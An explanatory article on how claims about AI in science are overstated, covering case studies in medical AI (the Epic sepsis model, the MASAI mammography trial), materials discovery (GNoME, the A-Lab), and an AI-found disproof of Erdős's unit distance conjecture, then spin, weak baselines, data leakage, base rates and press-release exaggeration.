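Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the company revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. This was sensible, but it also means that a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another.

A second Michigan study, in 2024, found a less obvious fault. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from signs in the patient's record that doctors already suspected it. The model scored 0.87 over a patient's whole stay. That fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection.

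An alert from a model with a poor accuracy score may still be useful. In a randomised test with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. One small trial at one site doesn't show that Epic's original figures were right. But it suggests that what staff do with an alert can matter as much as the model's accuracy.

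#### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, went much better. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, Lund University explains, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. So a radiologist still read every image. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts earlier results, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

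Those results left open whether screening with AI also missed more of the dangerous cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, answer this with the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

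| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. It did not show that AI support was better, because the interval also includes 1, meaning no difference. Yet ecancer carried an announcement that AI reduced later breast cancer diagnoses "by 12%". The difference was roughly 82 cancers against 93, which could easily be chance. The trade site AuntMinnie erred in the other direction with the headline *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*,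 although an interval cancer is by definition one that screening did not find.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while interval cancers differed by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish these cases.

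The same figures show why a score on stored images is a poor guide to performance in screening. Suppose a test collection contains 500 mammograms with cancer and 500 without. At MASAI's sensitivity and specificity, about 98% of the flagged images would show cancer. In the trial, only about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, so screening 1,000 women would correctly flag 6 of those 8 and wrongly flag about 15 healthy women. Only about 30% of the flagged women would have cancer, even though the sensitivity and specificity are the same.

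MASAI still provides far better evidence than most diagnostic tools have. AuntMinnie reported that no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had published results. MASAI supports a headline such as "AI helps radiologists find more breast cancers with less reading", at least for programmes like Sweden's. The trial took nearly five years from the first volunteer to the final paper, and it did not test whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

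### From a predicted crystal to a product

The search for new materials starts with calculating whether a compound would be stable. A computer arranges atoms in a repeating pattern, calculates the energy, and compares it with the energies of everything else the same atoms could form. If no other combination has lower energy, the compound counts as stable. The calculation usually assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal.

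Next a chemist has to make the compound, usually by mixing powders and heating them. The reaction may be too slow, an ingredient may evaporate, or the mixture may melt and set as glass. The chemist then has to find out what is in the crucible, a step called characterisation. In X-ray diffraction, researchers fire X-rays at the powder and compare the angles at which the rays scatter with the pattern they expect. Different compounds can have nearly identical patterns, and a sample often contains several compounds.

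Researchers must make a sample of a new material before they can measure its properties, such as how well it conducts electricity. In the last stage, scale-up, a manufacturer must make the material cheaply and purely by the tonne, and the material must survive years inside a device. Lithium cobalt oxide, the material that made the lithium-ion battery practical, went from a laboratory report in 1980 to a Sony battery in 1991, which is fast for a new material.

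#### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that predicts stable crystals. The *Financial Times* reported in the opening of its story, reproduced by Human Progress, that the researchers had "discovered 2.2mn crystal structures", more than 45 times the number known before.

That multiple is the number of new structures that looked stable divided by the roughly 48,000 already known. Many of the new structures competed with one another, and once DeepMind took this into account, about 380,000 remained, or eight times the number already known. Both counts are of predicted structures. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

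In April 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California published a review of the database. The Stack reported that they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use.

Their main technical complaint was that a computer model gives every atom a fixed place, while in a real crystal two similar metals often scatter at random over the same positions. A database can therefore list an ordered version of a long-known disordered compound as new, even though the ordered version may never form.

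DeepMind stood by its paper, pointing out that other scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. That is a fair defence of the method, since it shows that GNoME can find compounds that exist. But it offers little evidence about the other 99.8% of the 380,000 predictions, and it does not answer the objection about usefulness.

#### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the same day as the GNoME paper, a team centred on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the "A-Lab", a robotic laboratory that could make predicted compounds by itself. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

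For each target material, one model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones, and another chose the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of the product. Two more models interpreted the pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system used what it had learned about the reactions to try another recipe.

Chemists objected on social media almost immediately, partly because others had already made some of the compounds (Helix, 2026). Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) then re-analysed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the computer had predicted, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. They also criticised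 the automated reading of the X-ray data.

The A-Lab researchers replied that by "novel" they had meant new to the system, and formalized this in an *Author Correction* (2026) in *Nature*. Szymanski and colleagues accept there that the original wording was open to misinterpretation, and report a new manual analysis of the X-ray patterns, which outside reviewers checked. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data, and found the evidence for four others inconclusive. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

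| | As announced in 2023 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Meaning of "novel" | Left to the reader | New to the A-Lab, not necessarily to science |

The critics were right about novelty, and chemists probably knew many of the A-Lab's compounds already. But the robots did make most of the compounds they were aiming for, if a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, as the researchers say it does.

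The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also reports several limits. Many samples contained prominent by-products, and only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. Within the narrow range of targets the team chose, better predicted stability did not clearly make success more likely. Of the 17 failures, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the researchers later made two of those 11 compounds by regrinding the powder by hand and heating it to a higher temperature. These limits don't discredit a first run of a robotic laboratory, and "Robots make 36 predicted compounds in 17 days" would have been a good headline. It would have described the result without suggesting better batteries, since the experiment tested whether the compounds could be made, not whether they were useful.

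PubMed Central's version of the corrected paper still has the old one-sentence summary, which mentions "41 novel compounds", just below the new abstract. The broader gap between predicted and synthesized materials also remains. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts the millions of structures that AI has identified as stable with the several hundred that laboratories had made by the time the review was published.

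### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematical proof is a chain of steps, and if every step follows from the ones before it, the conclusion is true. There is no equivalent of a side effect or an impure sample to rule out. Traditionally, specialists check a proof by reading it, which can take years when the proof is long or few people know the field.

A proof checker is a program that checks a proof mechanically. The best known is Lean, a programming language whose first version Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). To prove in Lean that two even numbers add up to an even number, a user first defines an even number as 2 times some whole number, then states the theorem. In the proof, the user writes the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and shows that their sum is 2(*k* + *m*). A small program called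 the kernel checks each step, including the rule that allows the 2 to be taken outside the brackets. It accepts only steps that follow from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, or from theorems it has already checked.

A writer who cannot fill a gap in a proof can leave the placeholder "sorry", and Lean will list it among the things the theorem depends on. Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

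Checking a proof in Lean can settle a dispute quickly. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, skybrian quotes an account by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a maintainer of Lean's library. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard twelve pages of AI-written mathematics answering a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read them and asked for Lean code, which arrived four hours later. Confirming that the theorem was stated correctly and that the proof compiled took under five minutes. Bad claims can also fail quickly. On Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users, Buzzard recalled dismissing a much-discussed claim about the equations of fluid flow on the first day, because the Lean code offered as evidence did not compile.

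#### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a finer grid gives more. In a grid with spacing 1, a point can have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5: four along the grid lines, and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Shrinking the whole grid to a fifth of its size makes each of those distances 1.

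Larger grids allow more of these coincidences. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of every arrangement.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number.

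*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof and gives a shorter version. Erdős's grid corresponds to the number system made up of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. Within that system, Erdős used more and more primes to make many distances coincide. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Each factor adds a choice, and the choices multiply. With the right sequence of systems, their number grows fast enough to outweigh the added complexity. The resulting points lie in a space of many dimensions, and the last step projects them onto the plane while preserving the unit distances.

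The improvement is real but tiny. *Remarks* gives one possible value of *δ* as about 6 × 10^-38. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014 on the day of the announcement. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online list of the known bounds, people working with ChatGPT had posted values near 0.036 within about a week. The best upper bound on the exponent, 4/3, dates from 1984.

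#### How long the checking took

Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof before the company announced it. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt because he knows the relevant number theory, and he wrote that it did not take long to be convinced. Victor Wang pointed out that the argument is only a few pages long and people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

The machine check took longer, because someone had to translate the proof and everything it relies on into Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) announced a 33,087-line Lean version on 28 May. That version assumed two textbook theorems that nobody had yet put into Lean, and Buzzard had found errors in how the first draft stated them. On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. An AI model had written its 1.2 million lines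 in three weeks, while Lean's main library has 2.3 million lines, which volunteers built over nine years.

A computer can check a proof almost at once, but only after someone has written it in a form the computer can read, and how long that takes depends on the problem. An AI model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when one polynomial map can be undone by another, was an explicit formula that anyone could test. It appeared on a Sunday, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz soon confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

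People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the headline. Lean's standard distance between pairs of numbers is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. By that measure, two short columns of points one unit apart would give about *n*²/4 pairs at unit distance, and the conjecture would be false for a trivial reason. Morrison's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* therefore specifies ordinary distance in the statement to prove. Different results can also sound alike. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes a complete Lean proof from 11 June, produced in a single working day. The proof refutes Erdős's formula as he wrote it but does not establish OpenAI's stronger result.

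#### What a correct proof leaves open

A checker does not test whether an idea is new. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote *Remarks*, complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Colleagues would assume that a person who left out such work had not known of it, but a model has in some sense read everything. This affects who deserves credit, a question that has since caused open disputes.

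The importance of a result is also a matter of judgement. Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He had first misheard the news as a proof that Erdős was right, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas a counterexample might come from trying many things. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that several other experts agreed a proof would have been mathematically richer. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result had taught mathematicians something about geometry. It showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than anyone suspected, but it brought no powerful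 new geometric tools.

One correct proof also does not show how often a model is right. Wood pointed out that readers do not see all the times an AI's claimed proof was wrong. Wood also believed that if the right group of experts had looked for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much work as they put into understanding the AI's. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, partly because most people thought Erdős was right. If Wood is right, the model's advantage, still a considerable one, was that it put effort into an unlikely idea.

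Nobody has proposed a practical application for sets of points with many unit distances, and the mathematicians did not claim one. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that the same abilities would be useful in biology, materials science and medicine. They may well be, and the proof is evidence that the model can complete a long argument, but in those fields a correct argument still has to be tested in a laboratory or on patients.

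### Stages and the claims they support

The times below are rough, since few researchers have measured them systematically, and a single case can fall well outside the range.

| Field | Stage | Typical time | Strongest claim a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tools | Held-back data | Hours to weeks | "Model spots disease in records like those it learned from" |
| | External validation | Months to a year | "Model also works on records from other hospitals" |
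| | Prospective study | 1 to 2 years | "Model works on new patients as they arrive" |
| | Randomised trial | 2 to 5 years | "Care with the tool did better than care without it" |
| | Monitoring in use | As long as the tool is in use | "The tool still works here" |
| New materials | Predicted stability | Hours to days per compound | "Computer predicts that this compound could exist" |
| | Synthesis and characterisation | Days to years | "Researchers have made the compound" |
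| | Measured properties | Months to years | "The compound stores more charge in laboratory tests" |
| | Scale-up | Often 10 to 20 years | "Manufacturers can use it in a product" |
| Mathematical proofs | Specialists read the proof | Days to years | "Experts find the proof correct" |
| | Computer check | Minutes to run, hours to months to prepare | "The theorem, exactly as stated, is true" |
| | Other mathematicians build on it | Years to decades | "The result changed its field" |

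## How papers on AI research overstate their own results

A journal article can overstate a result before any press officer sees it. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared doctors with deep learning, a kind of machine learning that learns which features of an image matter. Researchers wrote in 61 of the abstracts that the AI was at least as good as the doctors. Only nine of the studies were prospective, and only six tested the AI in a working clinic. The typical study compared the AI with four experts.

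These claims may have been true of the stored images, but few of the researchers warned readers that this was limited evidence. They mentioned the need for prospective trials in only nine abstracts, and in none of the 23 where they called the AI superior to doctors.

An AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts was right 98% of the time in a non-randomised study, but 87% of the time in a later trial, one of the first randomised trials in the field. The trial enrolled 350 children at Chinese eye clinics, and senior consultants were right 99% of the time. AI did help in another early trial, where doctors who used it during colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it. So optimistic abstracts are sometimes right, but readers can't tell in advance which ones will be.

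### Spin in medical AI papers

Some researchers go further and recommend that doctors use their model. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on models that diagnose disease or predict its course. In 21 abstracts, researchers recommended the model for daily practice, and in 20 of those cases they had done no external validation. In the main text, researchers recommended clinical use without external validation in 74 of 133 papers (56%).

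In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined a larger and newer sample of 423 medical AI studies published in 2023. They presented the results at the Peer Review Congress, a meeting about the quality of scientific publishing. They count several practices that can produce spin, but give no single rate of spin.

| Practice | Share of the 423 studies |
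|---|---|
| Strong statements in the main text, such as "clearly shows" | 71% |
| Abstract's conclusion focuses selectively on significant results | 56% |
| Qualifiers in the abstract that hint at a stronger finding, such as "very" | 48% |
| Clinical recommendation in the main text, with no external validation in the same study | 24% |
| Leading words in the title | 9% |

Some of these practices are more serious than others. "Clearly shows" is a fair description of a clear result, so the 71% probably includes some harmless sentences. Recommending a tool that nobody has tested on another hospital's patients is much harder to defend.

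The fall from 56% of papers to 24% in about five years doesn't establish that such recommendations became less common, because the two teams chose different kinds of studies and defined the practice differently. Newer reviews of narrow fields aren't encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Cancer Detection*, from 2025, reports that most of the studies it covers still had no external validation data. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, also from 2025, covers 27 studies of AI for detecting a swollen optic nerve, most of which fell short of a standard checklist for reporting such work. Both reviews include older studies, so they don't rule out a recent improvement.

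It is also unclear whether AI papers overstate their results more than other medical papers do. *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature* cites an average rate of spin of 57% in published clinical trials. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a language model judged that 45% of 663 psychiatric abstracts had possible or probable spin, with lower odds in newer abstracts. AI researchers may have adopted a practice that was already common in medical writing.

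### Unfair comparisons and small test sets

Researchers often justify a new model by showing that it beats an older method, which is easier if they put little effort into the older one. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 on models that predict cancer outcomes. Of these, 35 (56%) used at least one strong word, such as "superior" or "accurate", that their methods and results did not justify. Dhiman and colleagues read each word in context, so this is better evidence of overstatement than a word count would be.

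Many of the unjustified words appeared in comparisons with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that estimates risk from a weighted sum of factors such as age and tumour size. A neural network can learn by itself that risk rises faster after a certain age, or that two factors are worse together. Logistic regression can account for these patterns only if the researcher builds them in. Many researchers compared a flexible machine learning model with the plainest version of logistic regression and concluded that machine learning was better. Of the 36 papers that developed more than one model, 32 compared them in the discussion. None had listed the comparison as an aim or calculated how many patients were needed to detect a difference.

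The researchers also tended to report the more flattering measure. Most relied on the area under the curve, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model overstated every patient's risk of dying by ten percentage points, the order and the score would stay the same. To catch this error, researchers have to check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually die. Researchers recommended clinical use as the next step in 11 papers, but they had checked calibration in only three of those.

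Weak comparisons are also common outside medicine. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 76 articles whose authors claimed that machine learning beat a standard numerical method at solving equations related to fluid flow. Of these, 60 (79%) compared machine learning with a weak baseline. The paper also found signs that researchers were leaving negative results unpublished.

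Even a fair comparison can mislead if the test set is small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Over 80% claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones, but fewer than 15% supported the claim with a significance test. Among papers on classifying images, the median improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical new method got five more images right.

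Suppose a new method gets 450 of 500 images right and the old one gets 445. On 25 images only the new method is right, and on 20 only the old one is. If the methods were equally good, each of those 45 images would be as likely to favor one as the other, and the new method would lead by five or more over a quarter of the time by chance.

Christodoulou and colleagues made a similar calculation for the published papers. For 86% of the classification papers, they calculated a more than 5% probability that the new method was not really better. A claim with a 6% chance of being false is still probably true, but the probability was above 30% for 58% of the papers, which is more worrying. Few papers report how often the methods agreed with each other, so they had to estimate this, but the broad result held under other assumptions. To show convincingly that a one-point gain was real, researchers would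 have needed at least eight times as many images.

### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model gets information during development that it would not have in real use, often from the test set itself. It usually makes the model's score too high. Suppose half the scans in a test set come from patients whose other scans were in the training set. The model recognises those patients and gets all their scans right, but it gets only 70% right for patients it has never seen. Its overall score is 85%, but its accuracy would be 70% in a hospital that used it on new patients.

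Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study in which researchers built a model to predict gene mutations from tissue images and tested it on patients whose data it had trained on. In another case, a model for predicting high blood pressure was given data on whether patients were taking drugs for the condition. The Epic sepsis model had a similar advantage when its inputs reflected doctors' existing suspicions.

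Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- **The training and test data are not properly separate.** Some researchers have no test set at all. Others split the data correctly, but only after using all of it to fill in missing values or to choose which variables the model should use.
- **The model uses information it should not have,** as with the blood-pressure drugs.
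- **The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about.** One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected 22 papers that had reported data leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. Leakage therefore occurs in many fields, but the totals don't measure how common it is, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. Among those reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging.

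In a closer check of one field, Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose authors had tested their models on separate data and shared all their data and code. Four of them, all published in top political science journals, had leakage, and only those four claimed that complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the area under the curve.

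Peer reviewers could not have caught these errors by reading the papers, because they were in the data and code. Other researchers can rarely look for them either. Nagendran and colleagues found that the code was available for only six of the 81 studies they reviewed. Leakage can therefore go unnoticed for years. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* collected over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

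Leakage differs from spin because the researchers usually believe their own score. Narayanan acknowledges several such failures in his own earlier work. More careful wording does not correct the error, since a modest sentence about a model that is "85% accurate" is still wrong if the true figure is 70%. A model tested with leakage may still be useful, but the test does not show how good it is.

### A "95% accurate" test for a rare disease

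A correct score can also give the wrong impression. Suppose a clinic uses an AI test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 20,000 people, and 1 in 200 has the disease. The test would be expected to flag 95 of the 100 people with the disease, but also 995 people without it, so only about 9% of the positive results would be correct.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
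| Positive result | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| Negative result | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Suppose a test screens 20,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and gives the right result for 95% of the sick and 95% of the healthy. It correctly flags 95 sick people but also flags 995 healthy ones, so only 8.7% of its 1,090 positive results are correct. The test is 95% accurate, while a program that labeled everyone healthy would be 99.5% accurate. Someone who tests positive might reasonably take "95% accurate" to mean a 95% chance of having the disease.

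The test could still be useful. A positive result raises a person's chance of having the disease from 0.5% to 8.7%, which may justify a second test. Only about 1 in 3,800 people with a negative result has the disease.

The same test looks far better on a collection of cases in which the disease is common, as with the mammograms in the MASAI example. In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the median share of diseased cases in the test set was 44%. At that share, about 94% of this test's positive results would be correct.

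A recent example concerns aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* reports that when a model detects a dissection, it is right 80% of the time. That figure assumes that 30% of patients have one, which may be realistic for a hospital that scans only patients whose doctors strongly suspect a dissection. If 1 patient in 100 had one, fewer than 1 in 10 positive results would be correct.

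Papers that report certain performance measures may also use more promotional language. Graham and Ghotra (2021), in *Metric selection and promotional language in health artificial intelligence*, used a machine-learning classifier to find promotional sentences in 1,200 abstracts. The promotional share was 12% higher, in relative terms, when researchers reported the area under the curve, and 16% higher when they reported F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. Both measures are useful for comparing models, but a patient can't use either one directly to interpret a positive result.

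On average, about 23% of the sentences in an abstract were promotional, only slightly more than the 20% that earlier research found in biomedical abstracts generally. Graham and Ghotra counted any favourable comparison with doctors as promotional, even if the data supported it, so their figures measure promotion, which is not quite the same as overstatement.

### The growth of promotional language

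Promotional language in research papers was increasing long before chatbots. University of Tsukuba's *Increasing levels of "hype" language in grant applications and publications* (2024) summarises an analysis of research that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1985 and 2020. Neil Millar and colleagues tracked 139 adjectives, such as "revolutionary", "vast" and "exciting", in the abstracts of the resulting papers. Almost all of them became much more common, closely following the trend for the same words in grant applications. The researchers suggest that scientists who learn to sell a project to a funder then describe their findings the same way, but a wider change in how scientists write could also explain both trends.

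Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, searched 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 for the same list of words. Promotional words became more common in all 23 fields, and the overall rise sped up from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Business papers used the most promotional words for much of the period, but computer science papers now use more.

To look for the influence of AI writing tools, Cunningham and colleagues counted how often abstracts used 300 words that language models favor, such as "delve" and "underscores". In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of abstracts with the most of these words had promotional scores about 30% higher than the quarter with the fewest.

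AI tools probably make abstracts more promotional, but this comparison can't show by how much. Researchers who like to oversell may be keener to use a chatbot. The same word may also raise both scores, since "groundbreaking" is on the list of words typical of AI and "ground-breaking" is on Millar's list of promotional adjectives.

Machine-learning papers show a similar trend. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) studied abstracts from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Sensational words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to three in a 180-word abstract. The rate rose more slowly in preprints from other fields.

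One extra adjective does little harm, and it may be accurate. Researchers who have made something new have good reason to call it "novel", and machine learning produced much that was new between 2015 and 2024. The disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture that OpenAI announced in May 2026 is clearly novel. Dhiman and colleagues criticize strong words, but accept that promotional language can engage readers and help convince funders that research is worthwhile.

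Novelty is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. The list of words in Millar's study also included some about the severity of problems, such as "dire" and "devastating", and almost every word on the list became more common. It isn't obvious why a more innovative field would have more use for words like "dire".

Counting words cannot show how much of the growth is overstatement. Cunningham and colleagues' list includes "significant", which often just describes a statistical result, and "first", which may only give the order of events. *Hype or not?* (2025) gives the example of "essential", which is promotional in some sentences but technical in "essential fatty acid". It found that people with clear guidelines could reliably tell promotional uses from neutral ones, and that models trained on their judgements gave promising results. But reliably identifying promotional language does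 not show whether the praise is deserved. That requires comparing each sentence with the evidence, which nobody has done for 17 million papers, though Dhiman and colleagues did it for 62.

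## How press releases strengthen claims and how news repeats them

Press officers often start from papers that already overstate their results, so a release can mislead readers without exaggerating further. Most studies of press releases have measured the exaggeration that releases add and how much of it reporters repeat. Nearly all of these studies cover health research.

The best-known study of how press releases and news strengthen claims grew out of a complaint about reporters. In 2011, Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and colleagues published a brain-imaging study of healthy men. Those with low levels of a certain chemical in one part of the brain tended to score high on impulsivity tests. Thousands of people were rioting across England at the time, and one headline said that a lack of the chemical "spurs rioting". *The Power of a Press Release* (Hughes, 2014) recounts that Sumner's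 team at first blamed the journalists, then noticed that everyone in the argument was relying on anecdotes and decided to collect data.

### How the Cardiff team measured exaggeration

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with its journal article and with any national press stories about the research, 668 stories in all.

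They looked for three kinds of statement. The first was advice to change behaviour, from hints to explicit instructions to the public. The second was a claim that one thing causes another when the study had found only a correlation, meaning that the two tend to occur together. The third was a suggestion that a finding in animals, cells or computer simulations applies to people.

The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are "no statement" and "no relationship". Examples of the other five, from weakest to strongest, are "coffee drinkers have more headaches", "coffee is linked to headaches", "coffee might cause headaches", "coffee can cause headaches" and "coffee causes headaches". They counted a release as exaggerated if its headline or first two sentences rated higher on the scale than anything in the article's abstract or discussion.

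The researchers compared both the press release and the news story with the original paper. If the paper reports an association, the release says "might cause" and the news story says "causes", both the release and the story count as exaggerated.

A second person independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first coder 91% of the time, which is good agreement for judgements about wording.

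### What reached the news

On each count, at least a third of the releases went beyond the article. In the table, a "faithful" release is one that did not go beyond the article.

| Type of statement | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after a faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
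| Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues summarise each pair of news figures as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For causal claims, the calculation is:

After an exaggerated release: 0.81 ÷ 0.19 = 4.26

After a faithful release: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.22

Odds ratio: 4.26 ÷ 0.22 = 19.4

The published figure is 19.7, which the paper's abstract rounds to 20. Rounding in the percentages is enough to explain the gap. The 81% could be anything from 80.5 to 81.5%, and the 18% anything from 17.5 to 18.5%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 18 to 21. Counting the stories directly would not give exactly 19.7 either, because the researchers adjusted both the percentages and the ratio for clustering. A single release led to as many as ten stories, and stories based on the same release are not independent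 evidence.

An odds ratio of 20 is easy to misread as "20 times as likely". News stories were 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate a causal claim after an exaggerated release (81% versus 18%). For research on animals, cells or simulations, the odds ratio was 56, but stories were about nine times as likely to exaggerate. That odds ratio is also based on the least data. Only 19 exaggerated releases in this group got any coverage, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 211.

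By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 70% of the stories that exaggerated a cause followed a release that had done the same. For animal research, the figure was about 85%. In the remaining stories, the exaggeration came from reporters or people they spoke to. The riot headlines are among these, because Cardiff's release about the brain study had not mentioned riots.

### Spin that starts in the abstract

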